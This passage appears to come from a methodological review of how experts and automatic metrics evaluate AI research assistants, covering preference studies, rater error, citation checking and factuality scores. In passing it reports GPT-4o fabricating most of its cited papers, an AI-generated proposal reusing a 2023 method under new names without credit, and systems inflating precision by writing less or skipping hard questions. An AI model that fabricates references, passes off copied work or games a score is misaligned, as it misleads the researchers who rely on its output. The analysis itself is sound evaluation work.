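The disadvantage is that a preference doesn't show the reason for it. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert's preferences mostly followed that expert's own marks for relevance and coverage, while another's depended far more on whether the citations supported the claims. These two experts may prefer different reports even when they agree entirely about what the reports contain.

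Per-criterion ratings, which score each quality separately, show the reasons behind an expert's judgement. Hwang and colleagues' near-experts and deep experts ticked every irrelevant paragraph and rated on a five-point scale whether the report covered everything they expected. They also picked five to eight central claims and checked them against the cited evidence. These tasks and the medals together took 90 minutes for three reports, compared with 45 to 50 minutes for the medals alone.

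Even when raters score each text on a scale, their scores can depend on what they see next to it. Asai and colleagues had raters score both answers in each pair, and the same human answers were paired with answers from three different AI systems. Raters called the human answers useful 84% of the time when they appeared beside answers from GPT-4o alone, 63% beside the smaller OpenScholar and 58% beside the larger one. Differences between raters may explain part of the gap, since between one and three experts read each pair. Still, the human answers did worst beside the strongest system, as one would expect if raters compare the texts while scoring them. Usefulness percentages from studies that paired texts with different rivals therefore can't be compared.

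### Ties, double rating and cost

If raters must choose a winner, they will pick arbitrarily between two equally good reports. Allowing ties avoids this, but one expert may then call a tie where another sees a narrow win. The measured agreement can change greatly depending on how an evaluator counts these cases.

In the main experiment, two experts judged every comparison and gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. If verdicts were spread evenly over the three outcomes, chance would produce 33% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.32. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs on which only one expert called a tie. But the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit could add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The 82.9% would fit if those pairs got full credit, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners on about 17%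 of all pairs. It would also fit if those pairs were left out, with opposite winners on about 11%. On either reading, the experts seldom picked opposite winners, and most of their disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

Automatic scores rarely tie exactly, so Hwang and colleagues counted two scores as tied if the difference between them was below a cut-off. They set the cut-off so that ties were about as common in the automatic scores as in the experts' judgments.

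Double rating uses up time that could go to more questions. Suppose experts can manage 200 readings in total, and that verdicts vary from question to question with variance $\sigma_q^2$ and from rater to rater with variance $\sigma_r^2$. The variance of the average over 200 questions read once, and over 100 questions read twice, is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_r^2}{200} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_r^2/2}{100}=\frac{2\sigma_q^2+\sigma_r^2}{200}.$$

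If questions vary at all, single ratings estimate a system's average more precisely than the same number of ratings spent on double-rating fewer questions. But some double ratings are needed to tell how much the verdicts depend on the rater, so giving a random quarter of the questions to a second expert is a reasonable compromise. There is more reason to double-rate everything when checking a program text by text, as Hwang and colleagues did, because that identifies the pairs on which experts agree.

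Each comparison takes a rater 45 to 50 minutes, so having all 200 read twice takes about 320 hours and costs about $9,800 at the raters' average pay. Collecting per-criterion ratings in the same design would have taken 600 hours and cost $18,600, which helps explain why Hwang and colleagues collected them for only 45 questions. Asai and colleagues' expert writers needed 57 minutes per answer, or about 100 hours for all 108, but a rater needed only five minutes to compare two answers.

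### How well an automatic score matched the experts

The score that Hwang and colleagues tested comes from ScholarQA-CS2, the institute's own set of test questions. An LLM judge marks each report on four criteria, and the score is the average:

- coverage (Hwang and colleagues call it answer recall), the share of necessary points that the report includes;
- relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question;
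- citation precision, the share of citations that at least partly support their claims;
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support.

| Score compared with experts' preferences | All pairs | Pairs on which both experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a pair | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Text-level correlation (Kendall's tau) | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| System-level correlation | 0.40 | 0.60 |
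| System-level correlation without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Hwang and colleagues point out that the score agreed with experts (51.6%) almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (55.0%). That is a low standard. The pairs on which two experts independently reached the same verdict are a better test, and the score gave a different verdict on 38% of them (right-hand column).

The system-level figures depend heavily on Elicit, which the experts ranked fifth of six and the score ranked second. The two final rankings order four of the 15 pairs of systems differently, and three of those four pairs include Elicit. If the conversion to a uniform format lowered the experts' ratings of Elicit, part of the disagreement comes from the experiment and not from the score. The correlation of 1.00 covers only five systems, and the text-level figure reported with it is 0.36, which is too low to rely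 on for single reports.

The choice of LLM judge made little difference. Hwang and colleagues recomputed the scores with six judge set-ups from three companies, and agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

### Testing one criterion at a time

An expert may prefer a less complete report because its citations are better, so even a perfect coverage score would sometimes disagree with expert preferences. When a coverage score matches preferences poorly, either the score is bad or experts care about other things too, and preferences alone can't show which. Hwang and colleagues could separate the two explanations because their near-experts and deep experts gave both overall preferences and verdicts on qualities such as coverage for the same reports. The table shows how often each automatic score matched the experts' verdicts.

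| Automatic score | Near-experts' preference | Near-experts' rating on that criterion | Deep experts' preference | Deep experts' rating on that criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

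The coverage score matches the preferences less often than random guessing among the three outcomes, which would match a third of the time. It does far better when judged against the experts' ratings of coverage, so an evaluator who had only the preferences might have rejected it.

Citation precision did not improve, probably because the experts and the program each chose which claims to check. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the program had also checked. They agreed with it on 75% of verdicts about whether a citation supported its claim, and on 69% of verdicts about whether a claim had full support. When they differed on full support, the program was more lenient in 85% of cases.

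### Near-experts and deep experts

The automatic score matched near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs (tau 0.50), but deep experts' on only 57.3% (tau 0.25). Hwang and colleagues' explanation is that a language model has roughly a well-read general researcher's knowledge of a field, so it can predict that person's verdict. Deep experts have more specific expectations, for example about how thoroughly a report should support a claim, that the model's judgments don't reflect.

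A second follow-up fits this explanation. Experts reviewed 151 passages where they had disagreed with the program about relevance, and saw the program's reasons where it had given any. Near-experts and deep experts each insisted on their own answer only about one time in six. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the program's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

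But the evidence for the gap itself is thin. The near-expert figure comes from 60 pairs and the deep-expert figure from 75, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{60}+\frac{0.573 \times 0.427}{75}} \approx 0.084,$$

which is slightly more than the 7.7-point gap. The two experiments also used different questions, and another system replaced Elicit in the second. On relevance ratings the percentages went the other way, with the score matching deep experts more often than near-experts. The explanation is plausible, but a study with a few hundred pairs in each group could easily overturn it.

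### How the choice of systems moves agreement

Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for subsets of their six systems, keeping the texts, experts and scores the same.

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Score with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
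| The strongest and the weakest | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Agreement is high when the systems differ widely in quality, because most pairs are then easy to judge. An evaluator can therefore make an automatic score look better by including one poor system.

In the last row the score agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other, but a score can do this without any judgement, let alone superhuman judgement. Suppose each expert independently prefers the stronger system's report 83.7% of the time. Two experts then agree on $0.837^2 + 0.163^2$, or about 73% of pairs. A program that always picks the stronger system without reading either report agrees with an expert 83.7% of the time. These are almost exactly the figures in the table.

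So an agreement figure is useful only if the systems in the study differ about as much as the ones the reader is choosing between. The top row is the relevant one for someone comparing two versions of the same product. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed 55% of the time and Asai and colleagues' agreed 68%, but the two studies compared different systems, so the gap doesn't show that Hwang's experts were worse.

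### What "preferred 51% of the time" means

In February 2026, when *Nature* published the OpenScholar study, the University of Washington announced that 16 scientists had preferred OpenScholar's answers to expert-written ones 51% of the time. They preferred the answers from the version that uses GPT-4o 70% of the time, and those from GPT-4o alone, without OpenScholar's search through 45 million papers, 32% of the time. The 51% doesn't count ties, so the scientists preferred the expert-written answers less than 49% of the time.

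| Machine answer compared with the expert's | Preferred | Tie | Expert's preferred | Machine's share when there was a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% |
| OpenScholar, smaller version | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% |

The smaller version won more often than it lost, by 14 points. To see whether chance could explain that, one needs the number of comparisons. Asai and colleagues mention more than 400 expert evaluations for the three systems together, which suggests about 130 each, and the middle row fits 66 wins, 16 ties and 48 losses out of 130. The usual 95% interval for the share of wins is then

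$$0.508 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.508 \times 0.492}{130}} \approx 0.508 \pm 0.086,$$

or from about 42% to 59%. Among the 114 comparisons with a winner, the machine's 58% has an interval from about 49% to 67%, which just includes an even split. The smaller OpenScholar was therefore probably at least as popular as the experts' answers, but the study doesn't establish that it was more popular. At the same sample size, the 70% has an interval of 62% to 78%, well clear of a draw.

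The true intervals are somewhat wider because the comparisons were not independent. There were only 108 questions and 16 raters, and some raters read the same pair.

Experts can also write better answers than the human ones in this comparison. Each writer had just under an hour for an answer of about 290 words, and a specialist who spent a week on the question would be harder to beat.

### Preference and correctness

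A preference shows which answer a qualified reader would rather have after reading both. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press summary of the study, describes OpenScholar's answers as more helpful than the experts' around 50% to 70% of the time. Readers may take "more helpful" to mean more accurate, but the raters had little chance to check accuracy. They spent an average of five minutes on each pair of answers. The human answer and the smaller OpenScholar model's answer together have about 870 words, which take more than three minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That leaves less than two minutes to score both answers on several criteria, which is too little time to also check their 28 citations.

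Experts preferred GPT-4o's answer to a human specialist's in nearly a third of comparisons and called it useful 70% of the time, even though its citations were unreliable. On the 108 questions that the experts judged, an automatic check found that fewer than 1% of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Without a search tool, GPT-4o invented most of its references. In a separate test by Asai and colleagues, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine didn't exist. An invented reference doesn't make the sentence before it false, but a scientist who planned to follow up the references would have found the answer much less useful.

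The raters' comments suggest that they responded more to coverage and relevance than to citations. Asai and colleagues sorted 59 written explanations and found that 29% mentioned coverage, 23% relevance and 9% citations.

Experts' preferences still partly reflect correctness, because specialists notice blunders in their own field without looking anything up. They are less likely to notice a wrong number in a plausible sentence. A preference also only compares two answers, so both may be wrong.

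### Marking single statements

Raters can judge correctness more directly by marking individual statements as accurate or not. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kosmos*, a paper on an AI research agent of the same name. The agent takes a dataset and a research objective, runs analyses and literature searches for up to 12 hours, and writes reports that cite code or a paper for every statement. The researchers had scientists mark each of 102 statements from three reports as "supported" or "refuted".

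The scientists checked each type of statement from Kosmos differently. For a claim about the data, they ran their own analysis and had to submit the code. For a claim about the literature, they searched for papers themselves. Mitchener and colleagues withheld Kosmos's own code and citations so that nobody could approve a statement by following Kosmos's reasoning. For an interpretation, the scientists assumed that the reported results were correct and judged whether the conclusion followed.

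| Kind of statement | Marked "supported" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The explanations that came with the marks are more informative than a preference. In one case, Kosmos had reported a strong correlation in a group of mice, but the scientist who reran the analysis found only a weak, non-significant one, apparently because Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the animals. Even an expert in the field could not have found that error by reading the report.

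The overall 79.4% depends on the mix of statements. More than half came from data analysis, and a report with more interpretation would score lower. The figure for interpretations is rough, since 11 out of 19 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

The marking rules also affect the result, and some favour Kosmos. Scientists could mark a literature claim "supported" if parts of it had support and other parts were ambiguous. When a scientist answered "unsure", the researchers reviewed the statement and, if it was badly worded or lacked information, clarified it and asked the scientist to decide. Some marks may therefore apply to clearer statements than the ones Kosmos wrote. The "refuted" label works against Kosmos because it also covers statements that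 nobody showed to be false. One scientist refuted an interpretation with the comment "We just don't have enough information." Separate labels for "contradicted", "unsupported" and "unclear" would avoid most of these problems.

Readers usually care about a report's conclusions, which rest on several statements. Each Kosmos report contains three or four stories, with about 25 claims per story. At 79.4% accuracy, a story contains about five claims that a scientist would refute. If its conclusion depends on three particular claims and errors are independent, all three are correct only about half the time.

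Statement marking also misses omissions. Each scientist judged only what Kosmos had written, so a report could score 100% and still leave out the most important analysis. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to produce something new or interesting. Experts can find omissions by rating coverage, as Hwang and colleagues' raters did, or by writing down what a good answer needs before they read the AI's.

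## Errors that experts make when they rate

The scientists who marked Kosmos's statements may have made mistakes, and most evaluations have no way to count such mistakes. Evaluators usually report inter-rater agreement instead, but raters can agree on a wrong verdict.

Suppose two experts check 100 claims in a report, 30 of which are false. Fifteen of the false claims contradict something else in the report, so a careful reader will notice them. The other 15 can be caught only by checking the cited papers. Both experts read only the report, and both flag only the 15 contradictory claims. They agree on all 100 verdicts, so their kappa is 1, but they have missed half of the errors.

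When a question has a right answer and two raters give different verdicts on it, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on a share $a$ of the claims, their average accuracy is therefore at most $(1+a)/2$. For the 55% agreement among Hwang and colleagues' experts, the maximum would be 77.5%. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two raters can agree on everything and be wrong every time.

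A second rater may not be independent. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which second raters from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first rater, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

### Claims with known answers

An evaluator can measure raters' accuracy directly by hiding claims whose correct labels are already known among the claims they check. Huang and colleagues did this with doctoral students in five fields, including public health and control theory. Each student had published research in the area and wrote six questions about it. AI research tools wrote reports answering the questions, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students then labelled about 40 claims per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. They knew that their full pay depended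 on passing hidden tests.

The test set contained 143 known-answer claims, of which 120 were false. To make a false claim, the researchers took a real sentence from a report, inserted an error of a kind that AI tools make, and checked that the change had made the sentence wrong. That takes much less expertise than judging an arbitrary claim. Three examples show how small the changes were:

- A sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil credited one finding to a 2025 paper and another to a 2012 paper. The altered version swapped the two papers.
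- A report put resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered version had one per 300.
- In a study of 245 people learning languages on Duolingo, perseverance was among several factors linked to better listening scores. In the altered version it was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence.

For the 23 true claims, the researchers chose sentences that had a citation and stated a narrow fact, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the citation supported each sentence. About a month after the study, the experts saw how the researchers had built the known-answer claims and accepted the labels of all but one (99.3%).

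Working without AI help, the experts had labelled only 60.8% of these claims correctly, although they reported high confidence.

### What the 60.8% measures

A rater who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 83.9%, if "inconclusive" and "contradictory" both count as a rejection. The specialists scored 23 points lower. Rejecting everything works well here because most of the claims were inconclusive or contradictory, which also limits what the experts' score can show.

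| Rater | False claims caught (of 120) | True claims accepted (of 23) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 120 | 0 | 83.9% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 23 | 16.1% |
| Experts, if they accepted every true claim | 64 | 23 | 60.8% |
| Experts, if they rejected every true claim | 87 | 0 | 60.8% |

The experts must have caught between 53% and 73% of the false claims. The lower end is more likely because the true claims were easy to confirm. The experts probably missed nearly half of the planted errors, even though they were checking reports on their own subjects and knew about the hidden tests.

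The experts may have mislabeled fewer than four in ten ordinary claims, because only 27% of those claims lacked support. Suppose an expert accepts 90% of true claims and catches 55% of false ones. That expert would be right on about 61% of the known-answer claims but about 81% of the ordinary ones ($0.73 \times 0.90 + 0.27 \times 0.55$), whereas the rater who rejects everything would be right on 27% of the ordinary ones. Evaluators who use known-answer claims should report accuracy on true and false claims separately, since a single accuracy figure depends on the share of false claims they planted.

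The result also comes from only about five experts, since the 143 claims were spread over 15 reports and each expert checked three reports.

### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called Audit-then-Score, in which experts settle disputes instead of labelling everything once. It works as follows:

1. Experts label every claim on their own.
2. A fact-checking model labels the same claims and gives its evidence for each verdict.
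3. Wherever the model's label differs from the current one, an expert compares the reasons for both and changes the label if the model's evidence is better.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the labels.
5. Only then does anyone score the model, using the new version.

The cycle then repeats with a stronger model. Over three audit rounds, the experts' accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86% and finally to 90.9%. Because 120 of the 143 claims are false, rejecting every claim would score 83.9%, which the experts passed only after the second round. Their final score is still informative, because getting 130 claims right requires catching at least 107 of the false ones.

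The next table shows what happened to each known-answer claim in the first audit round.

| Expert's own label | Model's label | Label after the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right (expert corrected) | 32 | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (expert misled) | 4 | 2.8% |
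| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

The model corrected the experts eight times as often as it misled them. The last row shows the weakness of the method. When an expert and the model make the same mistake, there is no dispute, so nobody looks again. These shared mistakes made up 16 of the 28 errors that remained after the first round. A later model can reveal them only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

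The project took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. On the main test set of 621 claims, the experts' first pass took 65.5% of their time. The audits took the rest and became quicker as the number of claims needing attention fell to 361, then 247, then 182. An evaluator with less money could audit only some of the disputes. Huang and colleagues calculated that auditing a random three quarters of them in each round would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 76.2% for auditing a quarter.

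### Whether the experts lean on the model

An expert who sees a confident verdict with references may simply adopt it, but this was not the main pattern in the first round. The experts scored 80%, while always deferring to the model would have scored 73%, since it was right on 104 of the 143 claims. The experts had been told that both their own labels and the model's contained errors, but not how accurate the model was.

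That result comes from the weakest of the three models. Experts have less reason to check a model that is usually right, and its remaining errors are probably harder to notice. Hiding claims with known answers among those the experts rate can reveal this complacency, but only for errors like the planted ones. Swapped citations won't reveal a mistaken belief that both the model and the experts learned from the literature.

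The scoring may also be circular, because the final labels include changes that a model persuaded experts to make, and Huang and colleagues then used those labels to score fact-checkers, including that model. They recognise that the labels could drift towards the models' style of reasoning, and plan a new expert audit whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels. Experts who rated ordinary claims again a month later repeated 92.7% of their verdicts, but this doesn't rule out the problem because they could see the models' verdicts and reasons. A better check would be to have new experts who have never seen the models' output rate a random sample. At 25 minutes per claim, 60 claims would take 25 hours.

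### Plagiarism that reviewers missed

Raters can also miss a fault because nobody asked them to look for it. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto had experts score research proposals for novelty and other qualities, and the experts rated those written by a language model as more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 researchers to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources.

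The researchers examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on the researchers' own topics, generated with the code from the 2024 study. Four were sample proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. The researchers scored each document from one (completely original) to five (its method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A four meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

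They gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a four or a five. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases (24% of the 50). The confirmed cases include two of the four sample proposals. One of these proposals describes a way to measure a language model's uncertainty, and each of its steps matches a step in a 2023 paper under a different name. For example, the proposal calls the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The expert reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the overlap.

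People who are told to find plagiarism may see it where there is none. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier paper lowered the score by two points or more. They aren't neutral either, since researchers may be quick to recognise their own ideas in other people's work. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that the model borrowed more than a doctoral student would. The proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the 24% figure shouldn't be applied to current systems.

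Still, anyone can compare the uncertainty proposal with the 2023 paper, and the match is strong evidence that novelty ratings can overlook copying. Evaluators who care about novelty should ask raters to name the closest earlier paper, because that requires a search, while raters can answer "How novel is this?" from memory.

### Citations and length

Some features of a text impress readers who haven't checked anything. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's votes between answers from AI systems that search the web. Voters preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (estimated effects of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

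Researchers seem harder to impress. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made on SciArena, the voting platform for answers about scientific literature, and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, made by annotators with doctoral training. The table shows their estimates of how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a feature and the other measured differences stay the same.

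| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

Both groups preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. The ResearchQA annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can notice that mismatch without opening any sources, so the penalty doesn't show that the annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims.

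The evidence on length is inconsistent. In ResearchQA, length was the strongest influence Hou and colleagues measured, but the same two models wrote every pair of answers. If one model tended to write longer answers and was also better in other ways, some of its advantage would be wrongly attributed to length. This is less likely in SciArena, which compares 23 models and found no clear effect of length. Asai and colleagues' test with shortened answers also suggested that length mattered little.

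A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, because a longer answer may cover more. Rewarding irrelevant citations is harder to defend. The studies above report only correlations. To tell reasonable preferences from errors, an evaluator could add irrelevant citations or padding to some answers and show the original and altered versions to different experts. An easier precaution is to have raters open two or three citations in each answer before they vote.

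### Ratings that change over time

The same person may rate the same text differently a few weeks later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 scientists at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, days or weeks apart. In each round, each scientist scored six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper in their field. They didn't know the published idea would come back in the second round.

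The average score for overall quality rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Despite the paper's title, that rise isn't statistically significant (P = 0.121), and the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.0. An earlier version of the paper, which left out three scientists as outliers, reported a rise of 0.61 points with P = 0.005. Zhang and colleagues have since tried eight ways of handling outliers. The rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and P from 0.036 to 0.226, so a small rise is plausible but not established.

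The evidence that individual scientists are inconsistent is much stronger. The reliability of their repeated scores was 0.586, where 1 means that everyone gave the idea the same score twice. Even in the earlier version, where reliability was 0.72, a scientist's score had to change by about three points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed.

Drift in raters' scores can make a system look as if it has improved. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their AI system to the scientists' ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. But each scientist also rated one unchanged idea in both rounds, and the score for that idea rose by 0.44, so the corrected result was a loss of about 0.16 points. The interval around that result, −0.77 to 0.45, means a real gain of 0.29 is still possible.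 One repeated idea per scientist is too few to measure the drift precisely.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a much clearer drift in the opposite direction among members of the public. They studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The rise also appeared within individual users' votes, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it. The data contain no prompt texts, so harder questions could have contributed, although the rise persisted after controls for prompt type and difficulty.

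People's choices between the models were more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend. To find out whether a new version of a system is better than last year's, an evaluator should therefore have experts compare outputs from both side by side in the same session. If the evaluator has only scores from two different dates, some texts need to appear in both rounds so that the evaluator can subtract the change in their scores. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of correction, estimating each model's drift from votes on other unchanged models. The correction reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

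### Misreported ratings: the min-p study

Even when raters are careful, researchers can make mistakes in analyzing their scores. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined a 2024 paper by Nguyen and colleagues that had been among the highest-scoring submissions to a major machine learning conference. The 2024 paper introduced min-p, a rule that limits which words a language model can choose from as it writes. Nguyen and colleagues had people rate the quality and diversity of texts produced under different rules, and reported that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p, a common alternative.

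Schaeffer and colleagues found several problems in the published data:

- The paper left out the scores for a third rule, basic sampling, which made up a third of all the scores collected.
- The claim of consistency rested on a single test that pooled all the settings. In some of them top-p had a poorly chosen value that lowered its scores.
- Nguyen and colleagues wrote that participants often described min-p's texts as more coherent and creative. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the participants' comments, more people preferred basic sampling than min-p.
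- In a follow-up study that Nguyen and colleagues ran in response, they reported an average of 7.80 for min-p in one setting where their data give 5.80.

Schaeffer and colleagues also compared min-p with each of the other two rules, on both qualities and at three settings of randomness. Min-p was significantly better in five of these 12 comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for running 12 tests by lowering the threshold for each from 0.05 to about 0.004. Chance alone would be expected to produce 0.6 significant results before the correction, so min-p may have a small advantage in some settings, but the ratings don't support the claim that it was consistently better. Outsiders could check this because Nguyen and colleagues had published the individual scores and comments.

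## Checking claims and citations automatically

At the pace of Huang and colleagues' experts, one person would need a working week to check a literature review with 100 claims by hand. An automatic fact-checker can do it in minutes by splitting the review into claims and testing each against evidence it retrieves.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a system writes the following:

> In a 2013 trial, 400 mg of caffeine six hours before bed cut sleep by more than an hour, because it delays the body clock. The loss was as large in people over 65. Evening coffee deserves more blame than it gets.

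A typical fact-checker handles it in six steps.

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The first sentence yields four: a caffeine trial took place in 2013, the participants took 400 mg six hours before bed, they slept over an hour less, and caffeine delays the body clock. The other two sentences yield one claim each.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "The loss was as large in people over 65" becomes "Taking 400 mg of caffeine six hours before bed costs people over 65 more than an hour of sleep."
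3. It drops claims that nobody could check. Whether evening coffee deserves more blame is a matter of opinion, so five claims remain.
4. The program searches Wikipedia, the web or a collection of papers for evidence on each claim.
5. A language model reads each claim beside its evidence and labels it. Suppose the search finds a report of the trial and a separate study of caffeine and the body clock, but nothing on people over 65. Four claims then get the label "supported" and one doesn't.
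6. The program adds up the labels. Evidence supports four of the five claims, so the text's factual precision is 4/5, or 0.80.

The score depends heavily on the first step, splitting the text into claims. Suppose the trial measured only sleep, so it can't show why the participants slept less. The split removed the word "because", and with it the explanation that a sleep researcher would question first. Another program might keep the trial's details together and treat the explanation as a separate claim. Evidence would then support one of three claims, for a score of 0.33. A third program might judge whole sentences and pass only those that are fully supported. Neither factual sentence would pass, so the score would be zero.

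The model that splits a text into claims can also change what the text says. In *DecMetrics*, Minghui Huang (2025) gives the example of a biography that gets an actor's birth date wrong. If the splitting model corrects the date, the checker marks the claim as supported, and the biography gets credit for a fact it got wrong. Huang therefore also scores the split itself on whether the claims cover the whole text, follow from it and don't overlap.

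### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of this method in *FActScore*. They tested it on biographies of 183 people because biographies consist mostly of hard facts and Wikipedia covers people well. They checked individual claims rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

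Freelancers first checked the biographies by hand, at about $4 each. Wikipedia supported 42% of InstructGPT's claims, 58% of ChatGPT's and 71% of those made by Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. These models are old, but testing a scientific system only on famous topics may still overstate its accuracy.

Min and colleagues then automated the procedure. For each claim, the program finds the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, places them before the claim and asks a language model "True or False?" (Lage and Ostermann, 2025, *OpenFActScore*).

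SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and searched Google instead of Wikipedia so that it could check other subjects. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), it runs five searches per claim and relies on the snippets on the results page. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which adapts SAFE, describes how a language model then labels the claim supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

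Later in 2024, Song, Kim and Iyyer, in *VERISCORE*, criticised both programs for trying to check everything. SAFE used FActScore's instructions for splitting text into claims, and it extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" from ordinary texts. It also split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. A text can therefore gain or lose four points for a single statement.

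VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it. The table shows how the three programs differ.

| Step | FActScore (2023) | SAFE (2024) | VeriScore (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Every sentence, into atomic claims | As FActScore | Only checkable events and states |
| Make each claim stand alone | No separate step, but the search includes the person's name | A second pass rewrites vague references | The splitting model sees up to three sentences before and one after |
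| Drop what can't be checked | No automatic step | A third pass removes irrelevant claims | Opinions, advice and fiction are never extracted |
| Find evidence | Five Wikipedia passages | Five Google searches per claim | One Google search per claim, up to ten results |
| Label | Supported or not | Supported, unsupported or irrelevant | Supported or not |
| Add up | Precision | Precision and recall at a target length | Precision and recall at a target length |

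Song and colleagues had three people compare lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE had extracted from the same texts and pick the list with the least uncheckable content. The raters picked SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. This criterion favoured VeriScore, though, which was designed to leave out such content.

### Rewarding answers for how much they get right

A system can raise its precision by writing less. A literature review of one safe sentence has a precision of 1. FActScore has this weakness. It also skips requests that a model declines to answer, so a model that answers only easy questions looks more accurate.

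SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine precision with a form of recall. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $T$ the number of all claims and $K$ the number of claims set as the target. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of the other two, an average that stays low if either is low. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The table compares two answers at a target of 20 claims.

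| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| B | 21 of 30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

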